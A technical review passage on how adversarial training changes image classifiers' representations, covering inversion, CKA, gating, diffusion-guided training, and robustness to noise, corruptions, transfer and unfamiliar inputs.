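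The adversarially trained Restricted ImageNet network also gave recognisable reconstructions of photographs from ImageNet classes outside its nine groups, and of structured random patterns. Its representation therefore contains more information about an image than is needed to choose between the nine labels. Engstrom and colleagues also averaged the representations of two photographs and searched for an image whose representation matched the average. This produced a plausible intermediate image, whereas averaging the pixels gives something like a double exposure.

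### How far the image has to move

Engstrom and colleagues then limited the L2 length of δ and plotted how closely the search could match the target at each limit r:

min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r of ‖φ(x₁ + δ) − φ(x₂)‖₂ / ‖φ(x₂)‖₂.

A value of 0 is an exact match. For the standard network, the search got close to the target's representation without moving far from the source. For the adversarially trained network, it could not get close until r was much larger than the training limit of 3. Even at small r, where the match was poor, some of the target's features were visible in the image.

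A toy calculation shows why the two findings occur together. Suppose an image has one visible property and one faint one, with values (0, 0) in the source and (10, 0.1) in the target. A network computes the visible property plus 100 times the faint one, so the target's representation is 20. Gradient descent moves the source in the direction (1, 100) and reaches 20 at about (0.002, 0.2), where the visible property has hardly changed. If the network computes only the visible property, gradient descent must change that property by the full 10, which is 50 times as far, and the resulting image looks like the target.

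Engstrom and colleagues argue that the curves reflect more than local robustness, because the distances are much larger than 3. The toy example allows a more modest reading, in which the network has become less sensitive to faint patterns and stays that way outside the training ball. The curves alone fit either reading, so the case for meaningful features depends on what the reconstructed images look like.

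### Visualising single coordinates

A similar search can show what one entry of the representation responds to. Starting from an image x₀, it looks for the change that makes entry i as large as possible:

max over δ of φ(x₀ + δ)ᵢ.

In standard networks, this usually produces images that look meaningless or hardly differ from x₀. Researchers therefore add regularisation, such as randomly shifting the image during the search or penalising unnatural pixel patterns. This improves the images but makes it hard to separate what the network has learned from what the regulariser contributes. Even with regularisation, last-layer visualisations of two standard networks, GoogLeNet and VGG16, showed few recognisable concepts.

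Engstrom and colleagues needed no regularisation for their adversarially trained networks. For each entry they displayed, the search produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, including noise. For two randomly chosen entries, the test photographs with the highest activations contained the same patterns. They could also add stripes or red limbs to a photograph while preserving the rest of it by stopping the search as soon as the chosen entry exceeded all the others.

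### Recognisable features and discriminative power

These pictures are good evidence that adversarial training changes a representation, and the examples include randomly chosen images and entries. However, Engstrom and colleagues did not ask people to rate the resemblance, so the degree of resemblance is hard to compare between networks.

How closely an inverted image resembles its target also doesn't show how well the representation separates classes. A representation that copied the pixels would pass the inversion test perfectly, since matching it would reproduce the target, but it would separate the classes no better than the raw image does. Conversely, nobody could reconstruct a particular photograph from a representation with one entry per class, even if it separated the classes perfectly.

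On clean ImageNet images, the adversarially trained model is 18 percentage points less accurate than the standard model, even though its representations invert to more recognisable images. Adversarial training shapes the final layer too, so retraining that layer on clean images might close part of the gap. The training improved accuracy under attack, but nothing in the inversions suggests that it made the features more discriminative on clean images.

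All these networks trained against L2 attacks. Training against L-infinity attacks could favour different features and needs evidence of its own.

### Comparing layers

Some of that evidence comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) for comparing two layers, even in different networks. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) defines it through Gram matrices, which record how similar each pair of images is within a layer. If K and L are the Gram matrices of two layers, after centring, linear CKA is

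Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Suppose a layer with a single neuron gives three images the activations (1, 1, −2). Another layer gives them (−3, −3, 6), which differs only in scale and sign, so the CKA between the two layers is 1. A third layer gives (1, −2, 1), which groups the first image with the third instead of the second, and its CKA with the first layer is 0.25.

In a NeurIPS 2022 study, researchers used CKA to compare robust and standard networks. Their main networks were wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, most of them against L-infinity attacks at ε = 8. Others were trained against L2 attacks, distortions of the JPEG encoding, simulated snow or striped noise.

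In the standard network, clean and attacked images had similar representations in the first few layers but very different ones in later layers. The representations stayed similar in every layer of the adversarially trained networks, except the one trained on snow. The L-infinity results therefore agree with the L2 results in one respect, that small attacks change the representations of adversarially trained networks less. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found the same for networks trained with labels, without labels and with a combination of the two.

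CKA summarises all pairs of images at once, so it can stay high while individual images cross a decision boundary. Under attack, the L-infinity network labelled 99.03% of training images correctly but only 46.34% of validation images, compared with 86.36% of clean validation images. Networks can therefore have a similarity score near 1 at very different levels of robustness.

Adversarial training also made distant layers of the same network more alike. The pattern appeared with two other similarity measures, on two subsets of ImageNet, and with both PGD training and TRADES. This pattern differs from the "block structure" that *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes in large standard networks, where a run of neighbouring layers is nearly identical but differs from the layers outside it. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*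 (2022) attributes those blocks to one dominant direction of variation that passes through many layers. Seven robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard did not show such striking blocks.

High similarity between layers is not always desirable. Kornblith and colleagues found it in standard networks they had made too deep, where the later layers did not improve a linear classifier's accuracy. The later layers of a robust network may likewise do less to separate the classes, or they may preserve an arrangement that is already useful. CKA cannot distinguish these cases because it does not use the class labels.

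The NeurIPS researchers therefore split CKA into contributions from pairs of images in the same class and pairs in different classes. They expected same-class pairs to contribute less in robust networks, which would help explain those networks' lower clean accuracy. This held on CIFAR-10 and on an easy subset of ImageNet, but on a subset of similar-looking dog breeds, same-class pairs contributed much more in the robust network than in the standard one. The results are therefore inconsistent on whether adversarial training groups the classes more tightly.

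### Gating patterns

CKA compares whole layers, whereas Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, examined which units an attack switches on or off. A ReLU unit acts as a gate that is open when its input is positive. Their architecture, the deep linearly gated network, computes all its gates in a separate linear part. The rest of the network receives a constant input and the gates, so an attacker can change the output only by changing gates.

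Because the gating part is linear, each gate switches when the image crosses a hyperplane in pixel space, and Rao and colleagues could calculate each image's distance to each hyperplane. They trained networks on MNIST with 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 pixel scale. At many gates, the median distance was larger in the robust network than in the standard one, and attacks flipped the gates less often. Disabling the gates with the largest median distances sharply reduced the robust network's accuracy, which suggests that it relies on them.

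They also measured how much two classes' active gates overlap, as a percentage of the gates active for either class. These are averages of their published figures for the ten pairs of digits from 0 to 4, in a network with four convolutional layers:

| Training | Overlap on clean images | Overlap under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.7% | 81.2% | 10.5 points |
| PGD | 76.5% | 79.7% | 3.2 points |

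PGD training limits how far an attack can push one class's gates towards another's, but on clean images the classes overlap more than they do after standard training. A fully connected version shows a similar pattern in the overlap of active paths, which are routes through the network whose gates are all open. For 1s and 7s, an attack multiplied the overlap between the two digits by about 160 in the standard network and by less than 5 in the PGD-trained one. Before the attack, however, the PGD-trained network had more overlap between different digits than the standard network in all six pairs tested.

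Rao and colleagues then inverted the gates by changing a blank image over 50 steps until its gates matched those that were open, or closed, for more than 90% of a class's images. After PGD training, the resulting image looked like the class, even when they used the gates from attacked images. After standard training, the gates from attacked images produced noise. This extends the inversion result to L-infinity training, although only for small greyscale images and an unusual architecture.

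On MNIST, the fully connected network's clean accuracy was 97.7% after standard training and 66.4% after PGD training, so some of the differences may come from the PGD-trained network's failure to fit the data. The convolutional MNIST network lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy, which makes its overlap figures easier to interpret.

### Alignment and diversity

A network could make its representations perfectly stable by giving every image the same one. Any measure of stability therefore needs a companion that detects such a collapse. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used two measures from Wang and Isola. Alignment concerns the distance between the representations of matching inputs, here an image and its adversarial version. Uniformity measures how evenly the representations spread over a sphere after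 scaling each to length 1. In their usual form, the measures are

alignment: E‖z − z′‖², for matching inputs;
uniformity: log E[exp(−2‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)], for random pairs of images.

Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. If every image has the same representation, both are 0, which is the best possible alignment but the worst possible uniformity. If each of ten equally common classes has a single representation at right angles to the others, uniformity is about −2.1. Random directions in a space with many dimensions give about −4.

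On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training brought matching inputs closer together but made the representations less diverse. This supports the claim that representations become more stable, but the loss of diversity is a drawback. It need not reduce discriminative power, since the ten-point arrangement above has low diversity and still classifies perfectly, but that arrangement discards every difference between images of the same class.

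Features from a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise, were more diverse than either classifier's and more stable under attack than the standard classifier's. Huang and colleagues used them to guide adversarial training. For each attacked image, a small additional network translates the classifier's representation into the diffusion model's format. The training loss then rewards a high cosine similarity with the features that the frozen diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy of the original image:

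total loss = adversarial loss − 1.2 × cosine similarity.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no synthetic images | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| ImageNet, 4 million synthetic images (ConvNeXt-B) | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |

The CIFAR-10 attacks use an L-infinity limit of 8 and the ImageNet attacks a limit of 4. On CIFAR-10, the gain is large without synthetic images but small with 20 million, perhaps because images from the same diffusion model supply much of the same information. Noisy inputs alone don't explain the benefit. With a guiding network trained to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise, robust accuracy was 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without any guide.

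If diversity itself caused the improvement, more robust networks should spread their information over more dimensions. Huang and colleagues measured how many principal components (the directions in which the representations vary most) a CIFAR-10 network needs to retain 99% of its clean accuracy, and how many give the highest accuracy under attack.

| Training | Components for clean accuracy | Components for best robust accuracy |
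|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 14 | 9 |
| Adversarial with diffusion features | 42 | 22 |
| Adversarial with synthetic images | 11 | 11 |
| Adversarial with both | 15 | 23 |

Diffusion features raise the number of components and synthetic images lower it for clean accuracy, but both make the network more accurate and more robust. The number of dimensions in use is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a representation. A compact representation may have lost useful information or only information that did not generalise. The table includes no standard network, so it does not show how adversarial training alone affects this number.

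Huang and colleagues also tested how easily the representations break down into separate features, which bears on the superposition account. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that must rebuild each representation from a few active features (8, 16 or 32). Gorton and Lewis had earlier found that adversarial training makes representations easier to break down this way, and that the effect grows with ε. Adding synthetic images and diffusion features lowered the reconstruction error further. A representation with less information is also easier to rebuild, so low error alone would be weak evidence of cleaner features. But the diffusion features also raised the number of components, which makes loss of information a less likely explanation for the lower error.

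### Images that robust networks fail to learn

Averages over a dataset can hide images that adversarial training handles badly. Lee and Chung (2026) looked for such images in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. A small network can learn robustness by imitating a robust teacher's probabilities on attacked images, but a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student, and the paper studies why.

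Researchers trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four architectures, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds. They took each network from the point in training where it was most robust, then identified which of the 50,000 training images all 60 networks classified correctly and which all 60 got wrong.

| Architecture | All succeed ("learnable") | All fail ("unlearnable") |
|---|---|---|
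| MobileNet-V2 | 19,385 | 8,979 |
| 18-layer ResNet | 21,899 | 5,217 |
| 28-layer wide ResNet | 19,610 | 1,697 |
| 34-layer wide ResNet | 16,397 | 1,559 |

Lee and Chung reconstructed images from the 18-layer ResNet's representation. Reconstructions of learnable images kept their recognisable content, while those of unlearnable images were noise or distorted shapes. A robust representation can therefore look meaningful for most images and still fail to capture thousands of others. Misclassification alone does not necessarily cause this failure, because Engstrom and colleagues could reconstruct photographs from classes their network had never learned. Lee and Chung attribute the failure to limited capacity, which is consistent with larger architectures having fewer unlearnable images.

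Their theory explains the puzzle with a student that can represent one robust feature but not a second, which appears only in the unlearnable images. A teacher that can use the second feature is confident about those images. The student cannot use this feature, so it matches the teacher's confidence by memorising random details of each image, and an attacker can exploit those details on new images. If the teacher is uncertain about the unlearnable images, the student can match it without memorising such details. The proof assumes that the student cannot represent the second feature, so it shows the consequences of this limitation but not how often real networks have it.

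The experiments are consistent with this account. Lee and Chung measured each teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images by its entropy, which ranges from 0 for complete confidence to 2.3 for equal probabilities on ten classes. Averaged over five distillation methods, students of a teacher with entropy 0.059 finished with 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their accuracy under PGD fell 7.23 points from its peak. Students of a teacher with entropy 1.882 finished with 50.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their PGD accuracy fell 0.53 points. The teachers also differ in architecture and training, so entropy may not account for the whole gap. In a more controlled test, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. This worsened robust overfitting with the confident teacher but not with the uncertain one.

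### Whether geometry predicts robustness

If stable representations cause robustness, measuring them might be a way to check a defence. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 48 small, fully connected networks, each trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had standard training, and the others trained on one-step attacks of three types at strengths from 2 to 32. The main measure was normalised displacement, the average distance an attack moves a representation divided by the median distance between two clean images:

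mean of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ / median of ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ)‖₂.

Ismalej and colleagues also counted how often the original image was among the ten clean images nearest to its attacked version. They used a third measure, maximum mean discrepancy, to compare the overall distributions of clean and attacked representations. They calculated all three measures after compressing the representations to three dimensions. The compression method links each clean image to its attacked copy, which may make the pairs look closer than they are.

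The central finding is that defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and on the geometry of their representations. When each network faced the attack used in its training, the networks trained on an attack labelled "L-infinity" lost the least accuracy. However, their representations were the least stable, with an average displacement of 0.233 at strength 32. Only 30% of attacked images still had their originals among the ten nearest neighbours.

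The label is misleading. This attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies by ε, so only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full amount, whereas FGSM moves every pixel that far where the valid range allows. At strength 32, FGSM changed the images by more than five times as much in total. The apparent winner had faced a much easier test, as the accuracies at this strength show:

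| Training | Clean | FGSM attack | L2 attack | Rescaled-gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.3% | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% |
| FGSM | 85.9% | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% |
| L2 | 89.7% | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| Rescaled gradient | 91.4% | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% |

Networks trained on the rescaled gradient were the least accurate of the three defences under every attack, including their own. Smaller displacement corresponds to higher accuracy once all the networks face the same attack. Under FGSM at strength 32, displacement was 0.414 after standard training, 0.300 after training on the rescaled gradient and 0.206 after FGSM training, and accuracy increased in the same order. No adversarially trained network had a larger displacement than the standard one in any of the 45 comparisons.

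Displacement is still only a rough guide to accuracy. Training on the rescaled gradient reduced displacement by more than half as much as FGSM training did, but it recovered only about 15 points of accuracy under FGSM, compared with nearly 50 for FGSM training. A representation can move a shorter distance and still cross the decision boundary. The attacks took only one step, so these results do not show whether low displacement would predict robustness to PGD.

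## Tests on noise, corruption and new tasks

The evidence that adversarial training stabilises representations has so far come mostly from perturbations that an attacker computed. Cameras and weather also alter images, but these changes are not chosen to raise the loss. A network described as "less sensitive to noise" may therefore resist the worst perturbation in a small ball, random noise of a given size, or natural corruptions such as blur and fog.

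### How far worst-case robustness reaches

Robustness to every change of up to 8 per pixel includes robustness to random noise within that limit. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, but weak noise usually stays within 8. With a standard deviation of 2, each value in an image has about a 0.006% chance of changing by more than 8, so all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image stay within the limit about 82% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, about 24 values typically change by more than 8.

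Natural corruptions change pixel values by much more than 8. Fog that blends an image equally with white changes a black pixel by about 128, and halving the contrast around mid-grey changes a pixel of value 28 by 50. Robust accuracy at ε = 8 doesn't guarantee accuracy under either corruption, so only measurements can show whether adversarial training helps.

### Gaussian noise and the nearest error

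Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors under Gaussian noise have the same cause. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at an L2 distance D. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate μ under noise is therefore

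μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, the formula puts the nearest error about 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away, or 24 times as far. We should therefore expect adversarial examples this close in a network that makes occasional errors in noise. Doubling the distance to the nearest error to 0.47 would cut the error rate to about two in a million, so training that moves the boundary away from the image should also help against noise. Ford and colleagues found that the formula roughly predicted how far PGD had to move images to cause errors in real networks.

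The formula still gives a limit when the boundary is curved. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A network therefore needs a very low error rate on noisy images to resist large L2 perturbations of them. Evaluators can also measure accuracy under noise as a quick check on a new defence. Ford and colleagues reported that defences that only masked their gradients did not improve this accuracy.

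The relation concerns L2 distance, but PGD training often uses an L-infinity limit. The difference matters in the model with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. An attacker must typically shift each weak feature by 0.03 to reverse their average, a perturbation with an L2 length of 3. Reversing the strong feature takes a change of 1 in either norm. Training that drops the weak features therefore raises the L-infinity distance from 0.03 to 1 but lowers the L2 distance from 3 to 1, which is why that classifier became more sensitive to Gaussian noise. Whether real networks do the same depends on how their features are spread over the pixels.

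### High and low frequencies

Researchers usually test robustness to natural corruptions with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to ordinary test images at five severities. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training helped against all the noise corruptions and many kinds of blur, but made networks less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. At the highest severity of the CIFAR-10 contrast test, accuracy was 85.66% with standard training and 55.29% with adversarial training.

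Yin and colleagues base their explanation on spatial frequency. An image can be written as a sum of waves, where low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies describe differences between neighbouring pixels. The researchers added one wave at a time to test images and recorded the error rate. The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest.

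This pattern explains the results on corruptions. Random noise adds a lot of high-frequency content and blur removes it, so neither does much harm to an adversarially trained network, which makes little use of that content. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter low frequencies, which this network relies on more.

PGD training may have this effect because photographs have much less power at high frequencies than at low ones. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, found that the power in ImageNet photographs falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^2.46 over the middle of the range. A tenfold increase in frequency reduces the power by a factor of about 290 and the amplitude by a factor of about 17. An attacker with a fixed limit per pixel can therefore overwhelm high-frequency content much more easily than low-frequency content, so training a network to resist the attacker may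 lead it to rely on low frequencies.

The strength of adversarial training affects the balance between its gains and losses. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) showed that adversarial training with a well-chosen radius improves average accuracy on corrupted images and does better than adding Gaussian noise. The best radius was much smaller than the usual ε of 8, so a radius that suits adversarial robustness can be too large for accuracy on corrupted images.

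### An adversarially trained ImageNet network

Kihara and colleagues mainly study a network that learns from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. For comparison, they trained 34-layer ResNets on ImageNet by several other methods. These included ten-step PGD with a stated ε of 8, and training with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1 on the 0–1 scale) added to half the images.

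In one test, they added Gaussian noise to the images after filtering it to a narrow band of frequencies. The table gives accuracy under noise near the highest possible frequency and in tests that remove or alter colour and texture. The hue figures are averages over ten rotations of the colour wheel, one of which leaves the image unchanged.

| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian-noise training | PGD training |
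|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.90% | 74.35% | 66.02% |
| High-frequency noise | 44.3% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| Rotated hues | 61.8% | 62.6% | 50.6% |
| Greyscale | 62.45% | 63.32% | 49.50% |
| Pure black and white | 41.39% | 45.39% | 29.78% |
| Sketches | 23.70% | 25.39% | 21.27% |
| Edges only | 10.83% | 10.28% | 4.43% |

High-frequency noise lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 29.6 for the standard network. The drops depend heavily on the filter and the noise level, so they are comparable only within this experiment, but the difference is large and in the same direction that Yin and colleagues found.

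Changes in colour, by contrast, hurt the PGD-trained network more than the standard one. In greyscale, the PGD-trained network keeps 75% of its clean accuracy and the standard network keeps 85%, so the PGD-trained network's lower clean accuracy does not fully explain the gap. Kihara and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer use fine texture may rely more on colour. A hue rotation also changes many pixels by far more than 8, so PGD training gives no protection against it.

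The results on shape qualify the claim about discriminative features. Kihara and colleagues used images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the networks chose one of the two classes, the PGD-trained network chose the one matching the shape 57.2% of the time and the standard network 21.2%, compared with 95.9% for people. Yet the PGD-trained network was less accurate than the standard network on black-and-white images, sketches and edge drawings, which retain little besides shape. It evidently favours shape when shape and texture conflict, but is no better at recognising objects from shape alone.

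This comparison warrants caution because the PGD-trained network had 50 passes through the data and weaker augmentation, while the standard one had 120 passes. Kihara and colleagues also tested their event-based network on all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions but published no such results for the PGD-trained one, so the experiment cannot confirm the findings on fog and blur.

The training attack may also have been weaker than stated. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists a 50-layer ResNet with 54.55% clean accuracy after L-infinity training at ε = 8, and another with 69.13% at ε = 2. A smaller network with 66.02% looks more like one trained near 2. The attack would have been weaker if, for example, it acted on pixel values after the usual normalisation, which enlarges differences between them about fourfold. The resistance to high-frequency noise is real in either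 case, but the attack strength that produced it is uncertain.

### The "geometric blind spot"

Rajput (2026) argues in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* that PGD training mainly suppresses sensitivity in the attacked direction and can leave sensitivity in other directions unchanged or increase it.

The paper's main theorem is about standard training. It assumes that the correct output is a linear function of a signal and a nuisance, such as scanner artefacts that happen to correlate with a diagnosis. If the nuisance has coefficient ρ, the best prediction changes by ρ when the nuisance changes by one unit. The network computes a representation and then an output from it, and this second stage can magnify distances by at most a factor of L. The representation must therefore move by at least ρ/L on average, or about 0.36 when ρ = 0.5 and L = 1.4. The argument is sound for this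 linear model with Gaussian data, but it proves only that a network trained to use the nuisance must respond to it.

The extension to PGD training is weaker. Its proof assumes that a PGD-trained network must use the nuisance as much as a standard network does, because both must predict accurately. But the adversarial loss has a different minimum. As in the linear classifiers discussed earlier, a nuisance with a small enough coefficient increases the worst-case loss overall, so adversarial training drops it.

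The proof also treats the attack as having one fixed direction. PGD recomputes the perturbation each time training visits an example, so if training suppresses one direction until another does more harm, the attack switches to the other. This makes a large increase in sensitivity elsewhere less likely, at least in directions that raise the loss. It does not necessarily make sensitivity equal in all directions, and Rajput is right that some can remain outside the attacked direction.

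A measure of concentration in the proof points the wrong way. For a direction w, it divides the total squared sensitivity by the squared sensitivity along w:

A(w) = E‖J‖²_F / E‖Jw‖².

Here J is the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each entry of the representation changes with each pixel, and ‖J‖²_F is the sum of its squared entries. Rajput states that PGD training drives A towards its minimum of 1 along the attacked direction. If a network has sensitivities of 3 along that direction and 1 along another, A is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1. If training reduces the 3 to 0.1, A becomes (0.01 + 1)/0.01 = 101, so suppressing the attacked direction raises A instead of lowering it.

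The experiment can still be informative, even if the proof is not. Rajput trained a small vision transformer with six blocks on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD at ε = 4, and compared networks by a "Trajectory Deviation Index":

index = mean distance between images of the same class / mean distance between class centres.

Both distances are between representations, and lower values mean tighter classes. On clean images, the index was 1.353 after PGD training, averaged over three runs, and 1.093 after one run of standard training. Despite its name, the index on clean images involves no perturbation, so it describes how the classes are arranged, not how far an image's representation moves.

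The index is also a poor guide to how well the classes can be separated. If two classes differ by 1 in one coordinate and all images vary by 10 in another, the index is high, but a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. In Rajput's results, virtual adversarial training, a relative of PGD training that penalises changes in the output without using labels, had a worse index than standard training (1.276), yet a linear classifier on its last block was far more accurate (78.75% against 68.2%). After PGD training the accuracy was 67.3%, almost the same as after standard training. A higher index may simply mean that the representation keeps more of the differences between images of the same class, as the image reconstructions in the previous section suggest.

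The measurements that do involve noise favour PGD training. These are the index values when Rajput added Gaussian noise of increasing standard deviation, on the 0–1 scale:

| Training | No noise | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.093 | 1.215 | 1.584 | 2.053 | 2.468 |
| PGD at ε = 4 | 1.353 | 1.372 | 1.461 | 1.648 | 1.892 |

At noise standard deviations of 0.10 and above, the PGD-trained network has the better index. Over the whole range, its index rises by 40%, while the standard network's more than doubles. PGD training also reduced the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, estimated from 50 directions, from 34.58 to 2.99. For weak Gaussian noise, the mean squared displacement of the representation is about σ²‖J‖²_F, so the root-mean-square displacement fell about twelvefold. Part of that reduction could come from a general shrinking of the representation, but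 shrinking would not affect the index, which is a ratio of distances.

Accuracy followed the same pattern as these measurements. With noise of standard deviation 0.10, a linear classifier on the last block kept 94.8% of its clean accuracy after PGD training and 76.8% after standard training. At 0.20, the figures were 86.0% and 52.0%. A standard deviation of 0.20 equals 51 on the 0–255 scale, nearly 13 times the training ε, so PGD training helped even with noise far larger than the perturbations used in training.

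The evidence covers only one small network design, whose standard version reached 69.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On its other tasks, which include molecules, graphs and chest X-rays, the paper compares other training methods and leaves out PGD. Still, the direct measurements contradict the prediction that sensitivity to random directions would persist or grow. Outside the training ball, the noise claim is best supported for random noise, by these measurements and by Kihara and colleagues' result on ImageNet. Among natural corruptions, the claim holds mainly for those that add or remove fine detail, and it fails for fog, contrast and colour.

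Training on noisy images can also make a network resistant to noise, without any adversarial attack. In Rajput's experiment, a network trained on clean and noisy copies of each image kept 93.7% of its accuracy at a noise level of 0.10, about as much as the PGD-trained network. Because it was more accurate on clean images, it was also more accurate in noise, at 73.7% compared with 63.8% after PGD training. On ImageNet, adversarial training did better than noise training under high-frequency noise, as the table of Kihara and colleagues' results shows, so neither method is always better.

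Rajput also tried mixing noise strengths, with a penalty on how far noise moves the representation. Raising the training noise from 0.05 to 0.20 raised accuracy at a test noise of 0.20 from 46.08% to 69.05%. Varying the noise between 0.05 and 0.20 during training gave no better class arrangement at the published noise levels than training at 0.20 throughout. As with PGD training, training at a large strength also worked for smaller ones, but here it barely reduced clean accuracy, which was 81.36% with a training noise of 0.05 and 81.31% with 0.20.

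### Transfer to new tasks

If adversarial training produces generally useful features, they should help with images and classes that the network has not seen. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained networks on ImageNet against L2 attacks of various strengths and transferred them to 12 other datasets, including CIFAR-10, cars, flowers, food and textures. They used both fixed-feature transfer, which freezes the network and trains only a new linear layer, and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

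The robust networks often did better than the standard ones in both settings, although they were less accurate on ImageNet, so robustness can compensate for some lost accuracy. Among networks with the same training strength, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to transfer better. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness on the source task both contribute to transfer.

The best training strength was an L2 limit of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but most of the other datasets did best with limits about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution caused the difference. When they shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the curves of accuracy against training strength resembled those for CIFAR.

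Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 stretches each original pixel over a 7 × 7 block and adds no fine detail. This leaves a standard network's fine-texture features little to detect, while a robust network depends less on such features. That would explain why strong adversarial training helps with small images but can remove useful information from sharp ones.

A later comparison by Kihara and colleagues fits this account, even though the overall result is negative. They froze their 34-layer ResNets and trained a linear layer on each of 19 datasets. PGD training lowered the average accuracy by 1.8 points and did worse than standard training on 12 of the 19. The changes on individual datasets were much larger than the average:

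| Dataset | Standard training | Change with PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.8% | +14.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | +10.8 points |
| MNIST | 89.9% | +5.6 points |
| Chest X-rays | 87.3% | +2.9 points |
| Birds | 64.6% | −3.4 points |
| Cars | 46.9% | −8.7 points |
| Textures | 60.1% | −9.1 points |
| Flowers | 85.3% | −9.4 points |
| Food | 61.4% | −9.5 points |

The three largest gains are all on datasets of very small images. The losses are largest where classes differ in fine detail or texture. Kihara and colleagues tested only one training strength, while Salman and colleagues could choose the best of several for each dataset. That choice gives the robust networks an advantage over a single standard network, but a practitioner would do the same. The two results are compatible because robust features can transfer better at a suitable strength, even though a strong attack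 during training does not improve transfer in general.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* that adversarial training had the greatest advantage when few images were available for the new task. With more data, the network can learn during fine-tuning what its original representation lacked.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier in use also receives images that belong to none of its classes. Ideally, it flags them instead of giving a confident wrong label. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet by different methods. They tested 21 detectors on each network with eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from objects that resemble ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

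Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. These are averages over all detectors and image sets for some of the PGD-trained networks, for which Krumpl and colleagues cite Salman and colleagues' work:

| Training attack | Clean ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (ε = 0) | 75.90% | 88.90% |
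| L2, limit 0.5 | 73.22% | 87.50% |
| L2, limit 1 | 70.50% | 85.99% |
| L2, limit 3 | 62.86% | 79.85% |
| L2, limit 5 | 56.15% | 74.45% |
| L-infinity, ε = 2 | 69.13% | 83.42% |
| L-infinity, ε = 4 | 63.94% | 80.26% |
| L-infinity, ε = 8 | 54.55% | 70.62% |

Weak adversarial training only slightly worsens the detection of unfamiliar images, but detection gets steadily worse as the training attack becomes stronger. Detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accept, on average, 42% of unfamiliar ones with the network trained without attacks (ε = 0) and 71% with the network trained at an L2 limit of 5.

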